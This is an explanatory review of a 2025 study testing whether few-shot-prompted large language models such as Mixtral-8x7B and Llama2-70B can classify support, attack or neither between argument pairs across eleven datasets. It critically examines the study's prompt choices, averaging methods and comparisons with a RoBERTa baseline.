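# Gorur, Rago and Toni's study of large language models for relation-based argument mining

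## The task: deciding whether one argument supports or attacks another

Relation-based argument mining (RbAM) means deciding whether the first of two texts supports the second, attacks it, or does neither. In *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) tested whether general-purpose large language models can do this after seeing only a few labelled examples in the prompt, with no further training. They found that the best models can. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-source model, scored 82 out of 100 when support and attack were the only options and 68 when "neither" was also allowed. The best of the smaller models they had trained specifically for the task scored 76 and 59. GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B scored below that model in the two-way version, as did Llama2-70B in the three-way version.

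All three authors were at Imperial College London's Department of Computing, and Toni had co-written the 2015 paper that proposed the relation-based approach. They first posted the study under the same title as a February 2024 preprint, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2024), which used ten datasets instead of eleven and covered only the two-way version of the task.

### Where the task sits in argument mining

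Argument mining means extracting arguments from ordinary prose by computer. In their preprint, Gorur and colleagues divide it into three stages. A program first splits a text into units and finds the ones that argue for something. It then identifies the components of each argument, typically claims and the premises offered for them. Finally, it determines how the pieces relate to one another. Relation-based argument mining (RbAM) belongs to this third stage.

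Carstens and Toni (2015), in *Towards relation based Argumentation Mining*, argued against running the first stage separately from the third. Their example is a sentence stating that the British politician Nigel Farage went to private school and used to be a banker. A filter looking for arguments would discard this sentence because on its own it only states a fact. But it reads as an attack on the claim that Farage understands the common folk, because the reader infers that privately educated bankers don't. Filtering also saves limited work, because two arguments can be unrelated, so a program must still choose between support, attack and neither for every pair of arguments it finds. Carstens and Toni therefore proposed classifying pairs directly, and calling a sentence argumentative whenever it supports or attacks another.

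### The binary and ternary tasks

The *child* argument is the text that supports or attacks another, called the *parent*. In the binary task, every pair gets the label "support" or "attack". The ternary task adds the label "neither", which Carstens and Toni meant to cover both unrelated sentences and sentences related in a non-argumentative way.

Gorur and colleagues illustrate the task with three texts from an online debate about abortion:

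- *a*₁: "Abortion should be legal"
- *a*₂: "A baby should not come into the world unwanted"
- *a*₃: "Abortion increases the likelihood that women will develop breast cancer"

With *a*₁ as the parent, *a*₂ is a supporting child and *a*₃ an attacking one. Both labels depend on unstated premises. There is no mention of abortion in *a*₂, so the reader has to add that legal abortion would prevent some unwanted births. The reader also has to connect *a*₃ to the law, which it leaves out, by adding that a medical danger is a reason to forbid something. The labels do not depend on whether the arguments are true. *a*₃ counts as an attack because it would weigh against *a*₁ if someone accepted it.

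The natural label for the pair *a*₃ and *a*₂ is "neither", because a claim about breast cancer gives no reason to think that unwanted babies should or should not be born. The binary task does not include that label. Cocarascu and Toni (2017) give a similar example in *Identifying attack and support argumentative relations using deep learning*, with three texts about immunity for politicians. One supports the first, another attacks it, and those two are unrelated to each other.

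How much the third label, "neither", matters depends on where the pairs come from. On the debate site Kialo, comments are already linked to other comments as supports or attacks, so someone has already decided that a relation exists. A program working on raw text must also determine which sentences are related. If it compares every sentence with every other, a text of 50 sentences yields 2,450 ordered pairs, most of which are probably neither. In their preprint, Gorur and colleagues list the missing third label as a limitation, since most real applications would need it.

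### How the scores work

Researchers in this field mostly report F1 scores, which combine two simpler quantities. Take the label "attack". *Precision* is the share of the pairs a classifier labelled attack that really are attacks. *Recall* is the share of the real attacks that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier that finds every attack therefore cannot get a good F1 if most of the pairs it labels as attacks are not attacks.

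Each label has its own F1, and there are two common ways to get an overall score. *Macro* averaging takes the mean of the per-label scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. *Micro* averaging pools the right and wrong answers for all labels before computing F1. When every pair gets exactly one label, each error is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another, so pooled precision and recall are equal, and micro F1 is the share of pairs labelled correctly.

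The choice can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, 90 are supports and 10 are attacks. Classifier A labels 85 of the supports and 3 of the attacks correctly, while classifier B answers "support" every time.

| Classifier | F1, support | F1, attack | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reads the texts) | 93 | 33 | 88 | 63 |
| B (always "support") | 95 | 0 | 90 | 47 |

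B scores higher on micro F1 but much lower on macro F1. The invented proportions are close to those of the persuasive essays, a real dataset in the study where about 91% of the pairs are supports. Gorur and colleagues' headline results are micro F1 scores in the published paper but macro F1 scores in the preprint, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

### Earlier classifiers and the problem they left

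The first results looked encouraging. Carstens and Toni annotated 854 sentence pairs, described each pair by features such as word similarity and sentiment, and reached up to 77.5% accuracy with random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. Two years later, Cocarascu and Toni used one neural network to process the child and another to process the parent. Each network produced a short list of numbers, and a final layer used both lists to choose among attack, support and neither. The model reached 89.5% accuracy and an F1 of 89.

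The second figure needs some care because the training and test pairs came from the same collection. Cocarascu and Toni obtained it by cross-validation, which means training on most of a dataset, testing on the rest, and rotating which part is held back. Their baseline, a simple statistical model, labelled 78% of the pairs correctly when given only the words that occurred in the two texts combined, with no indication of which text was the parent. Vocabulary alone therefore seems to predict many of the labels in this dataset, and vocabulary differs between film reviews and presidential debates.

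In 2020, Cocarascu, Cabrio and colleagues tested how well classifiers perform on datasets they weren't trained on. For *Dataset Independent Baselines for Relation Prediction in Argument Mining*, they trained classifiers on one or two datasets from a collection of ten and tested them on the rest. The best reached a macro F1 of 54, where random guessing on evenly split pairs would score about 50. On speeches from the 1960 Nixon–Kennedy campaign, an earlier classifier trained on those speeches had reached an F1 of 77 for attack and 75 for support, while the best general classifier scored 45 and 56. Cocarascu and colleagues described their classifiers as performing homogeneously across datasets, which is fair, but the scores are low. They also conceded that a model trained on any one of the datasets would beat every general one on that dataset. Part of the problem was that successful systems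 had relied on features specific to their data, such as a sentence's position in its paragraph, which don't apply to a pair of forum posts.

Ramon Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues then compared several newer language models in 2021 and got an F1 of 70 with RoBERTa on transcripts of a US election debate and a British radio programme. Gorur and colleagues used RoBERTa as their baseline, training one copy on each dataset and testing it on the others. By then, researchers could build a decent classifier for a source if they had enough labelled pairs from it, but nobody had one that worked well on arguments from new sources.

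### The eleven datasets

The support and attack counts below come from Gorur and colleagues' preprint. The preprint did not include M-Arg, which they added for the published study. In M-Arg, supports outnumber attacks by roughly three to one.

| Dataset | Source of the texts | Support | Attack | Neither (share of all pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 402 persuasive essays | 4,841 | 497 | none |
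| Microtexts | 112 short texts on controversial issues, translated from German | 322 | 121 | none |
| Nixon-Kennedy | 1960 US presidential campaign | 356 | 378 | about 62% |
| Debatepedia/Procon | Two online debate sites | 319 | 261 | none |
| IBM-Debater | Claims about 55 debating motions | 1,325 | 1,069 | none |
| ComArg | User comments on two topics | 640 | 484 | none |
| CDCP | Public comments on consumer debt collection | 1,284 | 0 | none |
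| UKP | Web documents on eight topics | 4,944 | 6,195 | about 56% |
| Web-content | Forum posts, news, film and politics | 1,348 | 1,316 | about 34% |
| Kialo | Online debate site, collected in 2022 | 68,549 | 65,355 | none |
| M-Arg | Political debates | – | – | over 85% |

The shares in the last column are inferences from the published scores. For instance, one baseline answered "neither" to practically every pair and was right on 34% of Web-content, so about 34% of those pairs must be "neither". Similar arithmetic gives a lower bound for M-Arg, which is the figure shown.

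The datasets vary greatly in size. Kialo alone has 133,904 pairs, 84% of the total for the ten datasets with counts, so any average pooled over pairs is largely a Kialo score. CDCP has no attacks, so a program that always answered "support" would score perfectly on it. Only four datasets (Nixon-Kennedy, UKP, Web-content and M-Arg) contain pairs labelled "neither", and the ternary results are based on those four.

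Argument length also varies between datasets, averaging 11 words in IBM-Debater and 104 in Nixon-Kennedy. The meanings of "attack" and "support" vary too. In Web-content, praise for a Samsung phone's bigger screen counts as an attack on a comment calling an HTC phone the best on the market, although both comments could be sincere descriptions of good phones. In CDCP, a remark that people spend Sundays with family counts as support for a commenter's statement that they do no business on Sundays, although the remark is closer to an explanation than to an argument.

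Gorur and colleagues had to adapt several of the datasets, which had been built for other tasks. The essays dataset links premises to claims, and they turned these links into child–parent pairs. ComArg has separate labels for explicit and vague support, and for explicit and vague attack. They merged each pair of labels into one and used the debate topic as the parent. UKP labels how a sentence bears on a topic such as abortion, nuclear energy or school uniforms. A topic alone cannot be supported or attacked in the required sense, so they rewrote each parent as a sentence of the form "topic is good".

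That template comes from the longer preprint of the 2020 study. *A Dataset Independent Set of Baselines for Relation Prediction in Argument Mining* (Cocarascu, Cabrio and colleagues, 2020) had already turned "marijuana legalization" into "marijuana legalization is good". The template works well enough there, but "abortion is good" is more awkward, because plenty of people who want abortion to be legal would not put it that way. A sentence arguing that abortion is a sad necessity which the law should permit is for abortion as a topic, but arguably against the statement that abortion is good. A careful reader of the rewritten text could therefore give a reasonable answer on such a pair and have it marked wrong.

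### Is this different from stance detection?

Stance detection, an older and related task, means deciding whether a text is for or against a topic. Gorur and colleagues distinguish it from relation-based argument mining (RbAM), which relates two arguments to each other rather than an argument to a topic.

This definition works. In the abortion example, someone might reply to *a*₃, the breast cancer claim, that large studies have found no such link. The reply attacks its parent, *a*₃, but its stance on legal abortion, if it has one, is favourable, since it removes an objection. A program that looked only at the reply's stance on abortion would therefore get the label wrong. Even if it tracked which side each text was on, it would have to detect that the parent is on the opposite side to label the reply correctly.

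The distinction is much harder to find in three of the datasets. A typical IBM-Debater parent is the motion that all nations have a right to nuclear weapons, and its child reports that public opinion opposes nuclearization. Deciding whether the child attacks the parent is the same as deciding whether it opposes the motion. The researchers who built IBM-Debater presented it in a paper on stance classification. The same is true of a ComArg parent such as "Gay marriage should be legal", and of every UKP parent once the template is applied. In their preprint, Cocarascu and colleagues recognized the difficulty and chose not to train on UKP alone, because its parent is a topic instead of an argument.

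Together these three datasets hold 14,657 support and attack pairs, or 57% of all such pairs outside Kialo and M-Arg. A good score on them is evidence that a model can tell which side of a question a text is on. Testing the harder skill of following a reply to a reply requires parents that are themselves reasons for or against something else, which are found in datasets such as Kialo and Nixon-Kennedy. The abortion example is also an easier case when *a*₁ is the parent, because "Abortion should be legal" could be the title of a debate.

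## How the models were prompted

Gorur and colleagues gave each model a few labelled pairs of arguments, followed by an unlabelled pair, and took the model's continuation as its answer. They call the labelled examples the *primer*. A 2A2S primer has two examples each of attack and support, and a 1A1S1N primer has one example each of attack, support and neither. The main binary results come from a 2A2S primer and the main ternary results from a 1A1S1N primer.

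### From a pair to a label

Suppose the system has to classify the breast cancer claim, *a*₃, as a child of "Abortion should be legal". The prompt below keeps two of the four examples in the appendix of the preprint, in condensed wording:

```
Arg1: Elections would weaken lobbyists' hold on the choice of Supreme Court judges.
Arg2: A decision is harder to sway when more people take part in it.
Relation: support

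Arg1: ChatGPT will reach AGI level before 2030.
Arg2: AGI would need goals of its own, and where would it get them?
Relation: attack

Arg1: Abortion should be legal
Arg2: Abortion increases the likelihood that women will develop breast cancer
Relation:
```

Arg1 is the parent and Arg2 is the child. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. A language model predicts how a text continues. Each example ends with "Relation:" and a label, so the most likely continuation of the whole prompt is another label, in this case "attack". Only the last three lines of the prompt change from pair to pair.

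Another example in the preprint has a label that is hard to defend. The parent text is a recommendation to offer provocateurs a rational conversation, and the child text is an objection that no-platforming hinders productive discourse. Both are arguments for letting people speak, yet the label is "attack". For the published study, Gorur and colleagues tried new primers, drawn mostly from Debatepedia/Procon.

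The prompt can also include a task definition, which explains the labels and what the model should output. Prompts for the open-source models can use an instruction template as well, which encloses the text in markers that signal an instruction. Of the two main prompts, only the ternary one included the definition, and neither used the template.

In the published study, the models could only answer with one of the allowed labels. Such a restriction typically ignores the model's scores for all other words and takes the highest-scoring label as the answer. The preprint had no such restriction. Five models each labelled 159,604 pairs, and Gorur and colleagues found 43 answers outside the allowed labels among the total of about 798,000. Llama 2 13B produced 25 of them by answering "compare" on Kialo pairs. Mixtral answered "irrelevant" twice, which is close to the "neither" label that the binary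 task lacks. Gorur and colleagues left all 43 answers out of the results, and there were too few to affect the scores.

A one-word answer leaves no room for written reasoning, but it's not clear that this lowered the accuracy of Gorur and colleagues' models much. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) asked Llama models to reason step by step before answering. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 73% to 77% accuracy on UKP, but every Llama model they tested did worse with the reasoning step on Args.me, a collection of arguments from debate portals, where Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 77%.

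### The models and the hardware

Three of the models have publicly available weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama2-70B has 70 billion of them, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B has 7 billion. Mixtral-8x7B, also from Mistral AI, builds on eight copies of the Mistral-7B design. For each token (a word or part of a word), it selects two of the eight and combines their outputs. OpenAI has not released the weights of the fourth model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Gorur and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but to limit costs they used only samples of 4,000 binary and 2,000 ternary pairs. All five models are several generations old.

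The two largest open models were too big to run uncompressed on Gorur and colleagues' hardware, two RTX 4090 graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so Llama2-70B needs about 140 GB. The team therefore used 4-bit quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of 16 levels and stores a shared scale for each block of weights. This cut Llama2-70B to 37 GB and Mixtral from nearly 95 GB to 25 GB, according to the preprint. They also quantised Mistral-7B for consistency, though it would have fitted uncompressed.

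Rounding loses information, and only the preprint tests its effect directly. Llama 2 13B had a macro F1 of 62 at 16 bits and 64 at 4 bits, which is reassuring. However, the 4-bit version predicted "support" more often, its F1 for attacks in the Nixon-Kennedy data fell from 12 to 5, and it took three times as long per pair. The test covers one model and uses a different quantisation method from the published study, so it is weak evidence of the effect on Llama2-70B or Mixtral.

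| Model | Seconds per pair, binary | Seconds per pair, ternary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 1.18 | 1.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa baseline | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A raw text of 50 sentences has 2,450 ordered sentence pairs. Mixtral would need about 34 minutes to label them, and RoBERTa about 12 seconds. Labelling the Kialo dataset once with Llama2-70B takes about 44 hours.

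### How the primers were chosen

Gorur and colleagues tried several candidate primers on Mistral-7B and used the results to choose prompts for all the models. For the binary task they had four 2A2S candidates. Three came at random from Debatepedia/Procon, and they wrote the fourth, number 3, themselves. They tested each one on 4,000 pairs sampled from all the datasets, with and without the task definition and the instruction template. The scores are micro F1:

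| Definition | Template | Zero-shot | Primer 0 | Primer 1 | Primer 2 | Primer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 61 | 64 | 69 | 62 | 75 |
| yes | no | 60 | 73 | 71 | 71 | 74 |
| no | yes | 75 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 66 |
| yes | yes | 69 | 70 | 67 | 68 | 70 |

Two of the choices that Gorur and colleagues describe do not match this table. They write that they used primer 2 with neither definition nor template, but that combination scored 62, the lowest of the four primers in that row, while primer 3 scored 75. For zero-shot prompts, which have no examples, they write that they included the definition and left out the template because this gave the highest accuracy. In the table it gave the lowest, 60, and the best zero-shot setting scored 75. The choices they describe for the other primers match their tables.

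The choice of examples mattered a great deal for every type of primer. Without a definition or template, the four candidates' scores spanned 13 points, about twice the gap between Mixtral and the RoBERTa baseline in the main binary results. The five candidates for a 2A1S primer (two attacks, one support) ranged from 55 to 76. Adding the task definition to the 2A2S primers narrowed the range to 71–74, which suggests that explaining the labels can make up for poorly chosen examples.

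The definition helped even more in the ternary task. The three candidates each included a "neither" example from UKP, and the test sample had 2,000 pairs. The candidates scored 50, 41 and 37 with no definition or template, and 65, 62 and 61 with the definition alone. This makes sense, because a single example of two unrelated texts gives a model little information about which pairs count as "neither".

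Gorur and colleagues sampled the pairs from the same datasets they then used for testing. Researchers normally choose prompts on separate data, because a prompt picked for its score on a test set will look somewhat better there than elsewhere. With so few candidates and thousands of pairs, lucky selection probably adds only a point or so. The larger uncertainty is whether the chosen primer would also work well on arguments from a new source. The spread between candidates shows how much could be lost if it didn't.

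### How much the examples matter

An ablation study removes or changes part of a system to see what that part contributes. Gorur and colleagues ran the binary task again with smaller primers and with none. These are their scores on Kialo:

| Primer | Llama2-70B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 67 | 67 | 68 | 71 |
| 1A1S | 73 | 72 | 81 | 74 |
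| 2A1S | 62 | 77 | 80 | 76 |
| 1A2S | 69 | 75 | 80 | 67 |
| 2A2S | 81 | 75 | 82 | 70 |

Kialo is the safest dataset for this comparison because it has nearly equal numbers of supports and attacks. The ablation scores seem to be averages of the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by how often each label occurs, whereas the main 2A2S scores are the share of pairs labelled correctly. The two methods can give very different scores on unbalanced datasets but usually give similar ones on Kialo.

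Gorur and colleagues conclude that their approach is robust to different primers, but this isn't true of Llama2-70B. Its score falls from 81 to 62, below its zero-shot score, when the primer has one fewer support example. Its separate scores for support and attack imply that it still labelled about 66% of pairs correctly, so the fall is a little smaller than it looks. But it found only about a third of the attacks, which is odd because that primer had more attack examples than support examples. Mistral-7B varies by five points. Mixtral is robust to the choice of primer, scoring between 80 and 82 with each one, though it drops to 68 without any.

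Another reason to doubt the general claim is that Gorur, Rago and Toni selected each primer in the ablation from several candidates of the same type. The table compares only these selected primers, so it doesn't show the effect of an unlucky choice, such as the 2A1S candidate that scored 55 on Mistral-7B.

Gorur, Rago and Toni also conclude that more examples give better results. On Kialo this holds for Llama2-70B and Mixtral, but Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo did best with three examples. They suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo did well without examples because it follows the instructions in the zero-shot prompt well. It scored even higher with the 2A1S primer, which had no instructions.

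The averages at the bottom of their full table understate the effect of the primer. The 2A2S averages pool all the pairs, but the zero-shot and 2A1S averages match plain means over the eleven datasets, with the fractions dropped. Llama2-70B's zero-shot scores, for example, add up to 815, which gives a mean of 74.1, and the table has 74. The pooled figure in their appendix is 69. Using pooled figures throughout:

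| Primer | Llama2-70B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 69 | 68 | 70 | 74 |
| 2A1S | 68 | 76 | 80 | 76 |
| 2A2S | 81 | 75 | 82 | 71 |

The 2A2S primer therefore raises the averages of Llama2-70B and Mixtral by 12 points each, compared with 7 and 8 points if calculated from the printed averages. Llama2-70B's average with the 2A1S primer is printed as 76 instead of 68, which hides most of its fall with that primer.

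Part of the gain from examples may come from a weak zero-shot prompt. In the selection tests, Mistral-7B scored 75 with no examples when the prompt used the instruction template and left out the definition, the same as its best score with any 2A2S primer. Gorur and colleagues did not use that prompt in the full zero-shot test, so a better prompt might have closed much of the gap.

Later models are also sensitive to wording. Pietroń and colleagues wrote four zero-shot prompts for the same task and tried them on models up to GPT-5.2. Prompts that asked for a word such as "For" worked better on average than prompts that asked for a single letter. On UKP, a rough statement of the topic worked better than a carefully reconstructed thesis, which may be relevant to the "topic is good" template. Letting the four prompts vote, with ties broken by the model's stated certainty, raised average accuracy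 by 4.5 points on UKP and 2.8 on Args.me. Voting requires several queries per pair, but it makes the results depend less on any one prompt.

For the ternary task, Gorur and colleagues compared the 1A1S1N primer only with zero-shot prompts. The pooled scores were:

| Prompt | Llama2-70B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 54 | 61 | 58 | 61 |
| 1A1S1N | 54 | 64 | 68 | 60 |

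Only Mixtral gained much from the primer, and even its score fell on Web-content, from 57 to 48. UKP supplies about 72% of the ternary pairs and therefore dominates these averages. Mistral-7B's small overall gain depends on UKP, where the primer raised its score from 59 to 68. The primer lowered its score by 10 points on both M-Arg and Nixon-Kennedy. Since the "neither" example came from UKP, it may have helped Mistral-7B with that dataset's style more than with the task in general.

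### Fine-tuning as an alternative

Researchers can fine-tune a model by adjusting its weights on thousands of labelled pairs, instead of showing it a few examples in each prompt. Gorur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa but lacked the hardware to fine-tune the large models. Fine-tuning a whole model takes far more memory than running it, because the training program must also store how each weight should change.

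Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. It freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

*r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and α sets the size of the correction. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With *r* = 8, *A* and *B* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many, and training changes only those.

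Faugier, Armetta and colleagues (2024), in *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models*, used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B on one graphics card. The fine-tuned model is part of ADBL2, a tool that checks the support and attack links in a debate and helps users write new arguments. They trained it on roughly 6,200 Kialo pairs about law, politics and sports, and tested it on other Kialo pairs in ten subject areas, using the binary task. They compared it with an unquantised Mistral-7B given four fixed examples, much like the setup in the preprint.

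They report an overall macro F1 of 90.59% for the fine-tuned model, but the scores they list for the ten areas average 91.59%. The prompted model averaged about 75.5%. The gain of about 16 points extended to subjects that were not in the training data. On climate change, for instance, the score rose from 74 to 94. The fine-tuned model, which has 7 billion parameters, also scored well above the 82 that the much larger Mixtral reached on Gorur and colleagues' Kialo pairs, although the two samples differ.

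But all of this evidence comes from Kialo, and a model could learn how Kialo users write supports and objections without getting better at arguments elsewhere. Faugier and colleagues acknowledge that they still had to test the model on other datasets and on the ternary task. They also didn't train a smaller model such as RoBERTa on the same pairs, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the gain required a large model.

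Savingy and Yun (2025) provide that comparison in *AMELIA*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the ternary task with about 4,000 pairs from eight datasets, including the essays, Nixon-Kennedy and ComArg. On about 800 test pairs, the model had an F1 of 28 without examples, 36 with three examples and 87 after fine-tuning. DeBERTa, a smaller model similar to RoBERTa, scored 69. A single Llama model trained on eight argument mining tasks together scored 88. A version fine-tuned only for stance detection scored 95 on stance but 38 on relations, so learning to identify a text's stance did not carry over to this task.

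The prompted scores are close to what guessing would achieve on three equally common labels, and much lower than Mistral-7B's 64 in Gorur and colleagues' ternary test. The prompts and the mix of labels probably explain part of that difference. The fine-tuned score doesn't show how well the model would do on new sources, because Savingy and Yun split each dataset into training and test parts, so the model had trained on pairs from every source in the test. The earlier classifiers also did well under those conditions and then failed on unfamiliar datasets.

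Researchers with more computing power have also fine-tuned larger models. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) reports that Cabessa and colleagues, who presented at the same 2025 conference as Gorur and colleagues, reached an F1 of about 75 with LLaMA-3-70B on a three-way version of the task in medical texts. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) notes that fine-tuned large models now have the best results on standard argument mining datasets.

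That ranking can reverse on new data. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) had experts label 481 pairs from European Parliament debates as support, attack or neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no examples in its prompt, scored an F1 of 78, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73. The larger prompted models outperformed the smaller fine-tuned ones on these pairs. Prompting a large model therefore looks like a better choice than fine-tuning a small one, unless someone has thousands of labelled pairs from the source they care about.

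## What the tests found, and how far the scores can be trusted

Mixtral's lead over the best fine-tuned RoBERTa is fairly solid in the binary task. In the ternary task it is about half as large as the published averages suggest, and most of the models do worse on some datasets than a program that always answers "neither".

### The RoBERTa baseline

Gorur and colleagues trained each copy of RoBERTa for 50 passes over 75% of one dataset's pairs and kept the version that scored best on the remaining 25%. They used the copy with the highest average score on the other datasets as the baseline.

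This comparison is sensible because it shows what someone with labelled pairs from one source could expect on arguments from another. The binary copies averaged between 51 and 76. The best one trained in about 14 minutes on Debatepedia/Procon, which has only 580 pairs. The copy trained on Kialo took 54 hours to train and scored 74. In the ternary task, the best copy had trained on UKP.

Choosing the copy by its test results slightly inflates the baseline's scores. The large models had a similar advantage, since their primers were also chosen on the test datasets.

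| Model | Binary micro F1 | Ternary micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82 | 68 |
| Llama2-70B | 81 | 54 |
| GPT-4o-mini (samples only) | 78 | 63 |
| Best RoBERTa | 76 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71 | 60 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores have a sampling error of about one point either way on the binary task and two on the ternary task. The ternary error is too large to rank the model against Mistral-7B on that task.

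### Binary results by dataset

The last column below gives the share of pairs with the dataset's more common label, which is the score a program would get by always answering with that label.

| Dataset | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama2-70B | Best RoBERTa | Always the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kialo | 82 | 81 | 76 | 51 |
| UKP | 80 | 84 | 72 | 56 |
| Essays | 84 | 84 | 83 | 91 |
| Web-content | 69 | 69 | 62 | 51 |
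| IBM-Debater | 93 | 92 | 80 | 55 |
| CDCP | 86 | 81 | 82 | 100 |
| ComArg | 78 | 74 | 78 | 57 |
| Nixon-Kennedy | 58 | 69 | 54 | 51 |
| Debatepedia/Procon | 90 | 93 | – | 55 |
| M-Arg | 75 | 71 | 80 | 76 |
| Microtexts | 72 | 69 | 75 | 73 |

Mixtral beats the RoBERTa baseline on seven of the ten datasets used to test both, ties on ComArg, and loses on M-Arg and Microtexts. Its best results are on IBM-Debater and Debatepedia/Procon, where many of the parent texts are debate motions and the model mostly has to tell which side a text is on.

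On four datasets where most of the relations are support, Mixtral scores lower than it would by always answering "support". Always giving that answer would be useless in practice, but the comparison shows that the score of 84 on the essays is weaker than it looks.

Mixtral's F1 for attacks in the essays is 44. Together with its overall score and the number of attacks in the dataset, this implies that Mixtral found about two thirds of the real attacks, but that only about a third of the pairs it labelled "attack" were attacks. Someone using its labels to find objections in student essays would have to discard about two false ones for every real one. Llama2-70B also had an attack F1 of 44, and the other two models did worse.

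The Nixon-Kennedy texts have the lowest average across the four models, at 62. Gorur and colleagues attribute this to the texts' length, about 104 words, which gives a model more to process. The texts also seem messy. In an example from the preprint, the child argument starts with Nixon's votes against the minimum wage, then turns to signs in the crowd and a promise to ask three questions.

Length is probably not the whole explanation. Texts in Web-content and Microtexts average only 20 and 14 words, yet the four models' average score is just 67 on each. Llama2-70B also scored 69 on Nixon-Kennedy, 11 points more than Mixtral. Mixtral's separate scores for attacks and supports imply that it found only about a fifth of the attacks there and labelled nearly everything else as support.

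### Mixtral and Llama2-70B are about equal

Kialo dominates the pooled averages, so the second and third rows below recalculate them in other ways, using the published paper's scores and pair counts. Only the first row appears in the paper itself.

| Averaging method | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama2-70B | Best RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs pooled | 82 | 81 | 76 |
| All pairs except Kialo pooled | 80 | 82 | 74 |
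| Every dataset counted equally | 79 | 79 | 74 |

Mixtral's one-point lead over Llama2-70B in the published average is no reason to think it is better at the binary task. Without Kialo, Llama2-70B comes first, and if every dataset counts equally, the two models tie. Mixtral is faster, though, and needs less memory.

Mixtral's lead over RoBERTa holds up better. It stays at about 6 points without Kialo, and falls to 3.5 when the ten datasets they share count equally. (RoBERTa's averages leave out Debatepedia/Procon, its training data, on which the large models do well.)

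In the preprint, Gorur and colleagues had ranked Llama2-70B first, with a macro F1 of 75, against 73 for Mixtral, 70 for Mistral-7B and 68 for the best RoBERTa. These averages weight every dataset equally and include an attack score of zero for CDCP, which contains no attacks. This lowers all the scores by about four points but doesn't change the order.

The averaging method explains only part of the difference in ranking. Llama2-70B also beat Mixtral on Kialo itself in the preprint, 86 to 84, but lost 81 to 82 in the published study. The team changed the primer and the quantisation method between the two versions. Either change could plausibly reverse such a small gap, especially since Llama2-70B's score depends heavily on its primer.

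### Ternary results

About 58% of the ternary pairs are labelled "neither", so a program that always gave this answer would beat Llama2-70B and come within two points of GPT-3.5-turbo. The averages in the last row and the scores for always answering "neither" were calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama2-70B | Best RoBERTa | Always "neither" |
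|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKP | 69 | 68 | 62 | 56 | – | 56 |
| M-Arg | 80 | 66 | 65 | 51 | 83 | 88 |
| Web-content | 48 | 49 | 53 | 54 | 40 | 34 |
| Nixon-Kennedy | 62 | 41 | 37 | 29 | 49 | 62 |
| All four pooled | 68 | 64 | 60 | 54 | – | 58 |
| Without UKP | 64 | 54 | 55 | 48 | 59 | 61 |

Mixtral clearly beats the constant answer on UKP and Web-content. It only equals it on Nixon-Kennedy and falls below it on M-Arg.

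The published comparison with RoBERTa is also uneven. The best RoBERTa model was trained on UKP, so its average of 59 covers only the other three datasets, while the large models' averages come mostly from UKP. On those three datasets, Mixtral scores 64, and its lead shrinks from 9 points to about 4.5. Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo fall behind the best RoBERTa there, although Gorur and colleagues report that both outperformed all the baselines. Both beat the second-best RoBERTa model, which was trained on Nixon-Kennedy, when tested on the same pairs, but that model answered "neither" most of the time and scored no better than giving the same answer every time.

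Llama2-70B scores low largely because it rarely answers "neither". Its F1 for that label on Nixon-Kennedy is 8, so it labelled almost all the unrelated pairs as related. In the binary task, where a relation always exists, this tendency does not lower its score.

A high overall score can also hide weak results on support and attack. Mixtral scores 80 on M-Arg, mostly because of the "neither" pairs, but its F1 is only 19 for support and 19 for attack. On Nixon-Kennedy the figures are 33 and 13. Both datasets come from political debates, and M-Arg probably resembles raw text more than the other three datasets do, since 88% of its pairs are unrelated. These results suggest that Mixtral is not yet useful for finding which statements in a debate transcript are related. It does much better on UKP, where the parent is always a short statement about a known topic, scoring 52 for support and 64 for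 attack.

### The ARIES datasets

Gorur and colleagues also tested Mixtral and the UKP-trained RoBERTa on seven datasets from ARIES, a benchmark for identifying relations between arguments that came out in 2024:

| | MTC | AAEC | CDCP | ACSP | AbstRCT | US2016 | QT30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best RoBERTa | 45 | 46 | 51 | 66 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 62 | 56 | 63 | 61 | 63 | 62 | 66 |

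Mixtral is ahead on five datasets, level on US2016 and behind on ACSP. It gains 10 to 18 points on four of the datasets, which is more than its lead in the main ternary test.

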